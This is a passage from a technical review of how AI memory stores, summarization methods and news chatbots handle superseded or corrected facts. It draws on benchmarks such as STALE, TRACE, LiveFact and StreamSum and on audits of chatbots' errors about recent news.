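Graphiti detected most of the changes, making 157 invalidations for 179 replaced facts. But its default search returns both valid and invalid entries, and it ranked an invalid entry above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Putting the valid entries first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%, without another call to a model. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) also reports low scores for Graphiti on deliberately difficult cases, including 13% when a replacement used different wording. Scores on that test depend partly on finding the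 original phrasing, which Graphiti discards when it rewrites text as links.

LangMem merged versions of a fact into short histories with both the old and new values when GLM-4.6 managed the memory, but stored single values when Qwen did. Although such histories can be accurate, Qwen answered less reliably from them than from the single values.

Murshed's own version of ERASE, a published method that edits stored entries whenever a new statement arrives, shows the opposite danger, over-retraction. When GLM-4.6 made the edits and statements used full names, 98.0% of answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-14B made the edits, the method also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of the facts, no version appeared in the results. A better model at the answering step cannot recover facts deleted from the store.

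All these results come from small samples and from models that developers have since replaced. However, the problems with Mem0's storage and Graphiti's search are in the software, so a stronger model would not necessarily fix them.

### STALE: when nobody says that a fact has changed

In StaleBench, the new statement includes the new value, but people often leave the listener to infer what has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark only implies that an earlier memory is no longer valid. Both remarks are buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

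In half the results, both remarks concern the same attribute. For instance, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop assuming they cycle to work.

Each scenario has three questions:

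- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request mentions neither remark, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that used GPT-4o mini as their language model.

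| System | Same attribute: direct | False premise | Request | Other attribute: direct | False premise | Request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
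| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the existing models and memory systems tested. It usually recognised the change when asked directly, but it often accepted a question that assumed the old fact. Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight what A's victory means for taxes makes the same kind of assumption. The study has no results for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

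Some scenarios are open to dispute. In one, a user has grown used to life in Portland, then finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be travelling. Similarly, a person with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for their bicycle. Some low scores may therefore reflect reasonable caution.

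Chao and colleagues examined why LightMem fails on these updates. For the direct and false-premise questions, the new remark was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time. The problem started earlier, when LightMem stored the remark. The related old memory was among the three that LightMem looked up in 60.5% of cases, but the system identified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

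### CUPMem: deciding when the new fact arrives

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' prototype, makes this decision before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into categories such as health and location. When a new conversation arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. A model extracts possible changes in the user's situation.
2. The system collects the memories that the changes might affect. It searches the same category, related categories and the most similar memories elsewhere, so a broken leg can lead it to the memory about cycling.
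3. A model decides for each one whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
4. At question time, the answering model may rely only on active memories. It can use stale ones as history, and an "unknown" mark prevents it from falling back on the old value.

The "unknown" mark is what a store would need at 22:30 on election night.

With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem averaged 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the conversations directly. The full histories were too long for the model, but the researchers shortened them only by removing unrelated conversations, so missing evidence doesn't explain the 8.7% score. CUPMem's largest advantage was on false premises. On ordinary requests, it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so marking a memory stale did not ensure that the model applied the change when making a plan.

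STALE can't show whether CUPMem retracts memories that are still true, because a system that treated every old memory as outdated would do well on the direct and false-premise questions. A logic test in which every answer should change has the same limitation.

### Memory shared among several agents

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both over-retraction and the reuse of stale memories in teams of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. One agent leaves the team, four others change the plan, and the first returns with its old memories. It may remember a hotel that the team has since replaced, although the rest of the itinerary it remembers is still right.

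TRACE checks the returning agent's memories before the agent can use them. It removes those that a recorded change has replaced. It then looks for later events that might have undermined the remaining memories and verifies each suspected link. It also checks whether the agent is allowed to see each memory, whether the memory applies to the current task and whether it has a recorded source. If the memories that are left don't cover the agent's open tasks, TRACE resets or blocks the return.

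In one test, the old information was still valid in half the conditions and stale in the other half. Starting with an empty memory removed all the stale information but also all the valid information, while restoring the whole memory brought the stale information back. With three models, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the stale information. But with the Qwen model, agents that started with an empty memory answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.3% for TRACE, so most of these questions didn't require the old memories.

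Xiong and colleagues also tested TRACE on the STALE scenarios in which a change to one attribute affects another. TRACE beat the best of the simpler methods by 18.5 to 27.5 points, depending on the model. On a subset of these scenarios, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE brought no consistent gain on a benchmark where the new information explicitly replaced the old. The extra checking is therefore most useful for unstated consequences, such as what the official count means for A's cabinet.

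### OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a new memory system for ChatGPT. A background process reads past conversations and rewrites what the system remembers about the user. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the new system scored 75.1% on keeping memories current, up from 52.2% for the 2025 system.

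According to OpenAI, the test uses prompts where the passage of time affects the right answer. It therefore measures updates in the strict sense, and often the date alone is enough to predict them. For example, the memory "A will name a cabinet on Monday" needs updating on Tuesday, whoever won. The 75.1% figure doesn't show how well ChatGPT handles a report that turns out to have been wrong.

### When a correction is itself corrected

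Suppose election officials withdraw their 23:40 count at 01:00 because a clerk swapped two columns. A store that overwrites has already replaced "A won" with "B won" and must now remove "B won" too. It has no earlier fact to restore unless it also kept the original articles. Overwriting also makes matching errors permanent. If the program mistook a statement about a local race for one about the national race, it has lost the fact it replaced.

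A store that invalidates old entries still has both statements, but it shouldn't restore "A won" when "B won" is retracted, because the agency had already withdrawn the count behind A's win at 22:30. To handle this correctly, the store needs to record why it invalidated each entry and what supported that entry, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did, since a date of invalidation alone would not be enough.

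Dates can also give a false history. If the store records a mistaken report that "A won" as true from 21:00 to 23:40, it treats a revision as an update. The report should have only the dates on which the system created and retired the record. Graphiti's four dates make this distinction possible, but a model still has to determine whether the world changed or the report was wrong.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions two other designs that preserve old entries. APEX-MEM only adds entries and works out the current state when a question arrives, while TOKI moves overridden facts to an audit record.

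Murshed's comparison suggests that keeping old entries need not reduce accuracy. When the store matched facts by a list of names, invalidation and overwriting both put the current version first 97.2% of the time, though invalidation kept 995 entries and overwriting only 467. When the store matched facts by similarity, invalidation did slightly worse than overwriting, at 82.1% against 85.9%, because false matches pushed correct statements down the ranking. Neither StaleBench nor STALE tests what happens when a correction is withdrawn. StaleBench leaves out retractions that name an earlier statement as wrong, and each STALE scenario contains only one change.

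StaleBench tests old reports that arrive late, as when a website republishes the withdrawn count at midnight. When this happened to a quarter of the facts, a store that always kept the latest arrival fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. It returned only the outdated statement, so the answering model could not see that it conflicted with a newer one. A rule that replaced an entry only if the new statement had a later date stayed at 97.2%, but fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates. For the republished count, the rule would work only if the store used the time of the original count, since the time of republication would make it look like the newest report.

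## Tests built from unfolding news events

A memory store keeps facts as separate entries, but people usually read news as connected text. An election-night summary written at 21:30 might report candidate A's win, A's cabinet plans and the market reaction. If the reported win is superseded by midnight, all three statements need changing, although some readers will have already seen them.

Researchers have tested automatic summaries of developing stories since 2007, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted a task called update summarization. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes the next year's version, in which systems summarized ten articles in 100 words, then summarized the next ten for a reader who already knew what the first ten said. From 2013 to 2015, NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) ran a Temporal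 Summarization track, in which systems read a stream of web pages in time order and issued sentences about events such as storms and train crashes. In the first year, systems could also track changing values such as the number of deaths. *ZZISTI at TREC2013 Temporal Summarization Track* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2013) reports that this task drew 7 submissions, compared with 26 for the main sentence task. By the final year, only the sentence task remained.

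*TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) explains that systems earned credit for reporting relevant new facts, covering the important ones and being early, and could lose credit for wordiness. None of the track's scores measured whether a system withdrew a claim it had already published. Assessors collected the facts from successive versions of each event's Wikipedia article and credited each fact to the first sentence that matched it. A system could therefore publish an early death toll and keep the credit after Wikipedia's editors had corrected the figure.

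### What the evidence supports at each moment

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can judge what is known at a given time. The model labels each claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", rather than giving a probability as in forecasting tests. The researchers took 737 events from Google News in November 2025 and searched for evidence available three days before each headline, on the day itself and three days after. The evidence consists of web-page titles with their sources and dates. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, and human reviewers checked them. At each cut-off, the correct label is "ambiguous" unless the evidence available by then settles the claim.

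These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 18 models, along with those of a program that always answers "ambiguous":

| Model | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84 | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 76 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 79 | 81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 67 | 69 |

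No model beat the simple program before the event. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives the three labels equal weight. At the earliest cut-off, the program would get 30% on this score, while GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 64%. Llama 3.3 70B usually declared claims real or fake before anyone could have known. Llama 3.1 8B was much more cautious, but it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived. The paper has no results for models newer than GPT-5.2.

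LiveFact measures caution better than it measures revision. The correct label can change from "ambiguous" to "real" or "fake", but a claim that the evidence once supported never becomes false. LiveFact therefore doesn't test cases like an election night when "A won" has good support at 21:00 but has lost it by 22:30. The number of ambiguous claims also falls mostly before the headline, from 3,698 to 1,598, and then only to 1,489 over the next three days, so the benchmark tests little revision in the period when editors would issue most of their corrections.

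### Finding the latest event among many articles

A model that follows the news also has to pick out the latest event from articles about several stories. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamBench, a benchmark built from 15,354 articles about 605 events. The events belong to six large stories from 2016 and 2024–25, including California wildfires and two US presidential elections. A model reads up to a week of articles in date order and answers multiple-choice questions. An earlier event may have many more articles than the latest one, just as the first projection that a candidate has won might have more than the official count.

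The researchers compared answers with and without structural cues, which are short lists of each event's people, places, results, causes and effects. GPT-4o extracted the cues from the articles. Cues raised the accuracy of small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) by 5 to 10 percentage points, and brought the accuracy of models with at least 70 billion parameters to between 94% and 97%.

Cues raised accuracy by 11.1 points on questions that required counting and by 7.8 points on questions about the order of events, but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions about the most recent development. Even with cues, models made errors 21% of the time on questions about the current state of affairs. For example, when asked for the current Israeli deputy defence minister, a model chose Avi Dichter, who appeared in an earlier event, instead of Eli Ben-Dahan.

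Lee and colleagues conclude that cues help models of all sizes find facts but not reason about time. However, the largest model, Mistral Large, made errors on only 4.3% of the current-state questions, so the problem seems much smaller for large models. The cues also have no date field, so a cue can list two ministers without indicating who came later, and the model must work that out from the articles. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

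Newer models that search the web also have trouble with conflicting reports. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on difficult questions about fast-changing facts. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 70% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 49%.

To find the cause of a wrong answer, the researchers reran the model with only the documents that contained the right answer, then again with the other search results added. If the model answered correctly the first time but not the second, the other results had caused the error. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, this was the main cause of failure, ahead of not finding the right page.

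Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. Their benchmark adds newer pages that answer a slightly different question, old claims that an unreliable site has republished, and fabrications. They report that tests with mainly outdated misleading documents make the task look substantially easier than it is.

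### StreamSum: timelines that overturn a summary

Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, test what happens to a summary that already exists. Real revision histories are available for such work. *NewsEdits* (2022) contains over 40 million changes between versions of news articles, and *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) uses them to predict which sentences will need a factual update. But real edits also include changes of style. Zou and colleagues instead created synthetic timelines, which let them control what changed, for a benchmark called StreamSum:

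1. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed outlines of events, each with one main revision and a reason why the early reports would mislead.
2. A program collected real news articles to supply realistic names and details, favouring stories with preliminary figures or unresolved outcomes.
3. Claude wrote a timeline of four or five news updates for each event, then edited it for realism and consistency.
4. Claude wrote a reference summary of the final state of affairs.
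5. A scoring program, AlignScore, measured how well the growing timeline supported that summary. The researchers preferred timelines where support was weak at first and strong at the end.
6. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, checked the results and selected a varied set.

The dataset has 3,000 timelines, with 500 for testing and the rest for training and validation. In 235 of the test timelines, the main revision reverses an outcome. For example, early reports say that two missing backpackers may have been caught in floodwaters, and a later one says that rescuers found them alive on higher ground. In another 206, the main revision changes a number, such as the price of an electric car. The rest include changes of attribution, as when investigators first blame a lone criminal for a data breach and later link it to foreign intelligence.

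The revision types do not include support withdrawal, such as the agency's at 22:30.

### Detecting, masking and refilling

Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote a draft summary from the first half of each timeline. For full rewriting, the same model wrote a new summary from the whole timeline. For local repair, the researchers kept the draft and replaced only some of its words.

Local repair uses a masked diffusion model. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It can therefore use the words on both sides of a gap. The repair works as follows:

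1. A detector reads the full timeline and the draft. For each token in the draft it estimates p, the probability that the token is right, and gives the token a repair priority of 1 − p.
2. The program blanks out the tokens with the highest priority, up to 64 in a StreamSum summary.
3. A masked diffusion model called LLaDA fills the blanks in 32 steps, guided by the timeline and the rest of the draft. It works on four versions at once, and the program favours those that match the timeline best.
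4. The program inserts the new words and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

In one example, a draft about lithium-ion battery fires in Australia gives 1,800 incidents and three deaths, and the repair changes these to 2,140 incidents and eight deaths.

To train the detector, the researchers hid parts of good summaries and their sources, then had LLaDA guess the missing summary words. The detector learned to flag guesses that differed from the original. This method produces fluent errors without human labelling, but it also counts correct paraphrases as errors.

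A control experiment on DialogSum, a set of conversation summaries, suggests that most of the gain from repair does not depend on which words are chosen. Repair raised the average faithfulness score from 0.851 to 0.879 when the detector chose the words, and to 0.873 when the program chose them at random. In both cases the detector decided which summaries to repair, and its choice of words led to fewer edits. The study did not report this comparison for StreamSum.

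### What repair and rewriting achieved

The faithfulness score is again AlignScore, which estimates, from 0 to 1, how well a source text supports a summary. Here the source is the full timeline. The share of text changed is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version.

| Method | Faithfulness | Text changed | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from early reports | 0.543 | – | – |
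| Local repair in one pass | 0.635 | 36% | 0.3 s |
| Local repair in 32 steps | 0.690 | 31% | 7.7 s |
| Critique and revise | 0.717 | 27% | 9.5 s |
| Full rewriting | 0.860 | 87% | 7.7 s |

In "critique and revise", an ordinary language model finds errors in a draft, describes them in words and then corrects them. This method was more faithful than 32-step local repair and changed less text, but it took longer. Only the single-pass version of local repair was faster than full rewriting, and it was less faithful.

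Full rewriting was the most faithful for every major type of revision:

| Main revision | Timelines | Draft | Local repair | Full rewriting | Share of the gap that repair closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reversal | 235 | 0.556 | 0.691 | 0.863 | 44% |
| Number | 206 | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.853 | 50% |
| Attribution | 19 | 0.518 | 0.647 | 0.878 | 36% |
| Market or financial figure | 16 | 0.509 | 0.696 | 0.845 | 56% |
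| Status | 10 | 0.533 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 38% |

The last column compares the gain from repair with the gain from rewriting. Repair did somewhat better on numbers than on reversals, which would make sense if a new figure fits into the old sentence while a new outcome affects several sentences. The last three types have too few timelines for firm conclusions. In the paper's breakdown by type, repair changes 35% to 43% of the text, more than the overall figure of 31%. The paper does not explain the difference.

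Repairing a summary can make it less coherent. In one draft, the casino RoyalSpin was leading the vote for an award, but the organisers thought the race was still open. In the repaired version, RoyalSpin was leading in early counts, but the organisers moved the ceremony to Amsterdam. Both claims in the repaired version agree with the timeline, but they don't contrast, so the "but" between them no longer makes sense.

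Zou and colleagues used AlignScore both to select the timelines and to grade the summaries, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Because they preferred timelines whose early reports supported the final summary poorly, the drafts' score of 0.543 doesn't show how often summaries of real news go out of date. They also preferred timelines where a summary of the whole text could score well, which may favour full rewriting. In another experiment, they raised the score of a version of single-pass repair from 0.638 to 0.784 by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest AlignScore. That gain is hard to interpret because they used the same metric to choose the candidate and to grade it.

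AlignScore may also give a stale claim some credit, because the full timeline still contains the early reports and the claim can match one of them.

Two other checks avoid using AlignScore as the judge. One of the researchers read ten StreamSum examples without knowing which method had produced each summary:

| Summary | Outdated claims, on average | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 3.7 | 0 of 10 |
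| Local repair | 1.7 | 3 of 10 |
| Full rewriting | 0 | 10 of 10 |

In the other check, GPT-5.6 Terra counted an average of 1.97 outdated claims per draft before repair and 1.36 after. In both checks, repair removed some outdated claims but not all.

Rewriting worked less well on DialogSum, where it scored 0.826, below the original drafts' 0.851. Local repair scored highest there, at 0.879, when it changed only the quarter of summaries that the detector rated most at risk. Repairing every summary lowered the score to 0.858. However, AlignScore does not penalise omissions, so a draft can score well while leaving out the second half of a conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the drafts 0.01 out of 2 for including later information, and gave the rewritten summaries 1.96. It also counted an average of 0.49 new unsupported claims per rewritten summary and 0.33 per repaired summary.

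Small models wrote the summaries in these experiments. The study has no results for frontier models, which might introduce fewer errors when rewriting.

### When to rewrite, repair or issue a correction

A summary needs rewriting when much of it depends on the superseded report. At 23:40 on election night, B's victory affects the statement about who won, the plans for A's cabinet and the explanation of the market reaction. Changing only the winner's name would leave a summary in which B has won and A is choosing ministers. But if 87% of the text is different, readers who saw the earlier version have to compare the two to find out which facts changed, and any new sentence may contain a new error.

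Repairing a summary in place is better when a detail changes and nothing else depends on it, as when the electoral commission corrects the turnout from 61% to 62%. Readers keep a text they already know. But if the repair misses something, they cannot tell which claims were checked and which are stale, and a few new figures may make the summary look more up to date than it is.

Someone who read the 21:30 version won't learn from either method that it was wrong, so a visible correction is necessary whenever people may have relied on the old claim. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system that could supply one. The system splits new sources into separate claims and labels each as already covered, new or in conflict with the document. It then produces a log of the proposed changes, which a person can inspect alongside the edited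 text.

Martin and Van Durme tested the system by adding information from other languages' Wikipedias to English articles. The revised articles included 89% of the source claims, compared with 72% when a model rewrote each section from the raw sources. Both methods kept about 95% of the claims in the original English articles. The experiments had no human reviewer, so the system left conflicting claims out of the text. On election night, if a later report contradicted "A won", the summary would still include "A won" until somebody approved the change, so readers would need to see the conflict flag.

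A visible correction takes longer to read and has to repeat the old claim. That repetition could mislead a small model that later uses the page as a source, as labelled old values did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Giving the times of both reports should reduce that risk, as dates did in StaleBench.

At 22:30 there is no new winner to replace A, and deleting the sentence about A would leave earlier readers misinformed. The summary could instead read: "At 21:00 two outlets reported that A had won. At 22:30 the agency behind both reports withdrew its count, and the winner is not yet known."

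## Failures observed in news chatbots and automatic summaries

In StreamSum, researchers wrote the timelines and chose what each model would read, but in a chatbot that people use for news, the company's software decides whether to search the web and which pages to give the model. The evidence on these products comes from two large audits and from journalists who noticed wrong answers.

### Six chatbots on the day's news

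The larger of the two audits, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ran from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from the latest articles of each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each of the 2,100 questions had five options and was about a detail such as a figure, a date or a place. Six chatbots answered all of them with web search switched on.

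Of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With search switched off, scores on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Questions are easier when they come with answer options. On April 6, 2026, the researchers asked another day's questions with and without options, and average accuracy was 87% with them and about 71% without. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points for Grok 4 and the two Gemini models, and by about 22 for GPT-4o mini.

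All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% for the other news services. They often answered Hindi questions from English-language pages. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, using another site's figure. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, the five strongest chatbots were wrong about 16% of the time in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere.

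Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The chatbot preferred its own reasoning or earlier beliefs to the page | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
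| It misread the right page | 3.3% |
| It confused times or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes, both retrieval failures, account for over 70% of the errors. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

### Whether the audit tested superseded reports

Suzgun and colleagues do not say whether any of their questions concerned a report that an editor had corrected or later events had overturned, and they do not score such questions separately. The 1.8% figure for time errors (27 answers) is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because errors in the second category often involve confusion about time too. For example, if a chatbot found the 21:00 article on election night but missed the official count, the judges could reasonably have classed the error as "a related page with different details".

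Two of the published examples involve lower figures than the BBC reported. These could be early counts that later reports superseded, but the paper does not say so. In one, BBC Arabic reported that Moroccan authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found articles that put the number at 50,000, which was not among the answer options, and chose 10,000. In the other, the BBC reported that six children were among the nine people killed in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and GPT-5 answered five.

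The Moroccan example also shows how multiple-choice questions can hide a model's outdated answer. The wrong options were near misses or confusions of details from the same article as the right answer, so a superseded figure would appear among them only by chance. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen2.5-7B chose from a list, as it returned old preferences less often.

Other features of the audit made the task easier than ordinary use. Each question began with the date, as in "Today is February 10, 2026", which signals that the model's training data may be out of date. Every question also had a definite answer, and in the version without options, the graders marked "I could not find" as wrong. In ordinary use, that response would be right if someone asked who had won at 22:30 on election night, when the result may not yet be known.

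### Questions that assume something false

People who have read a superseded report may build it into their next question, for instance by asking when A will take office. In a related test on four days of the audit, the researchers changed one fact in each US and Canada question and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. One altered question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, when in fact his father had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson" instead of rejecting the question.

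These are the results for 100 altered questions per chatbot:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On normal questions, all four scored between 88% and 96%. Grok did best on the altered questions because its search often found the right facts, even though it noticed fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude. Claude often pointed out the error but then chose a wrong option, so a person reading its full answer would at least have had a warning.

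The false premises in this test had never been true, and news sites had not reported them. A superseded premise could be harder to reject, because a search for "A wins election" would return real articles from respected outlets. In STALE, models often accepted questions that assumed an outdated fact, but no one appears to have run such a test on news chatbots.

### The European Broadcasting Union and BBC study

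The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the second audit with the BBC in May and June 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 open questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

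*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers about the news. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which includes misquotation. The study lists outdated information among the most common kinds of factual error but does not count it separately, so neither the 45% nor the 20% shows how often answers were outdated.

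The journalists' examples include several clear ones:

- In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope. He had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him.
- ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.
- Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described those of 2024 and left out those of May 2025.
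- Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

All of these are updates in the strict sense, because the old statements were true when outlets published them. The question about deaths in the March 2025 Myanmar earthquake is more like election night, because the reported death toll kept changing. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers to that question, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

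Some of those answers mentioned an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the figure came from a forecasting model, which gave that range a probability of 35%. A reader could easily mistake it for a count. Presenting the estimate this way resembles reporting a forecast for A as a result, except that the probability was 35% instead of 97%.

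The chatbots also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters had added. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when it should have written "we don't know".

The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. Both models have since been replaced. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used some paid versions and both rounds were small, with 362 and 237 answers.

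The two audits do not contradict each other. The one that reports accuracy above 90% scored a single fact per question, while the one that found problems in nearly half the answers checked each whole answer for any serious fault. Neither includes the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

### When the new report does not reach the model

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

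The training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and *Wired* called the error expected behaviour. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time.

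Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. An automatic routing system determines when to search, and companies do not disclose how it works. A question about a president who has held office for years can look answerable from the model's weights alone. Perplexity gave *Wired* a different explanation for its own error, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

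The Tow Center's explanation is plausible, but its test cannot confirm it, because far more articles about the capture were online on January 5 than in the first hours. A search that failed on January 3 might have succeeded two days later. Asking the question many times on the same day, with search forced on in half the attempts, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

ChatGPT's denial went beyond its evidence. It could have said that it had no record of the event, but its weights dated from 2024 and contained no evidence about January 2026. Gemini made a similar mistake in the EBU and BBC study when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

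Chatbots had trouble with new events in July 2024 too, when political news in the United States changed several times in eight days. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) records how some of them answered:

| Event | Chatbot | Early answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Donald Trump's rally, July 13 | ChatGPT | No assassination attempt (after five hours) | By the next day |
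| The same | Perplexity | No reports that anyone had been shot (after some hours) | Later that day |
| Joe Biden's positive covid test, July 17 | Perplexity | Biden did not have covid | Not reported |
| Biden's withdrawal from the election, July 21 | ChatGPT | Biden was still running | An hour later |
| The same | Copilot | – | Almost immediately, if asked directly |

Most of these answers are consistent with a model that had not yet received the news, and the delays of an hour or more suggest that some systems were slow to pick up new articles. Perplexity, however, had found some coverage of the rally, since its answer included accurate information and links. It may have read early articles that did not yet mention gunshot wounds. If so, it failed because it relied on superseded reports, not because it had none. The Post does not list the pages that Perplexity used.

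Some chatbots avoided errors by not answering. When asked who was running for president, Copilot declined to answer, and Meta AI correctly named J.D. Vance as Trump's running mate before replacing the answer with a link to voting information. A refusal does not show whether the system had the latest news.

A search can also run normally but return only old pages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the main study, describes how Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had accurately reported a 2023 CBC article, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. The article was right when published and needed no correction, so the model could have recognized it as outdated only from its date.

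### When the chatbot has the news and keeps the old account

In one answer about the pope, Copilot contradicted itself by naming Francis as the current pope and then adding that he had died on April 21, 2025. Detecting the contradiction did not require information about Leo XIV, because a pope's death ends his papacy. This is belief inertia in a conclusion that depends on a changed fact, like expecting candidate A to name a cabinet after learning that candidate B has won.

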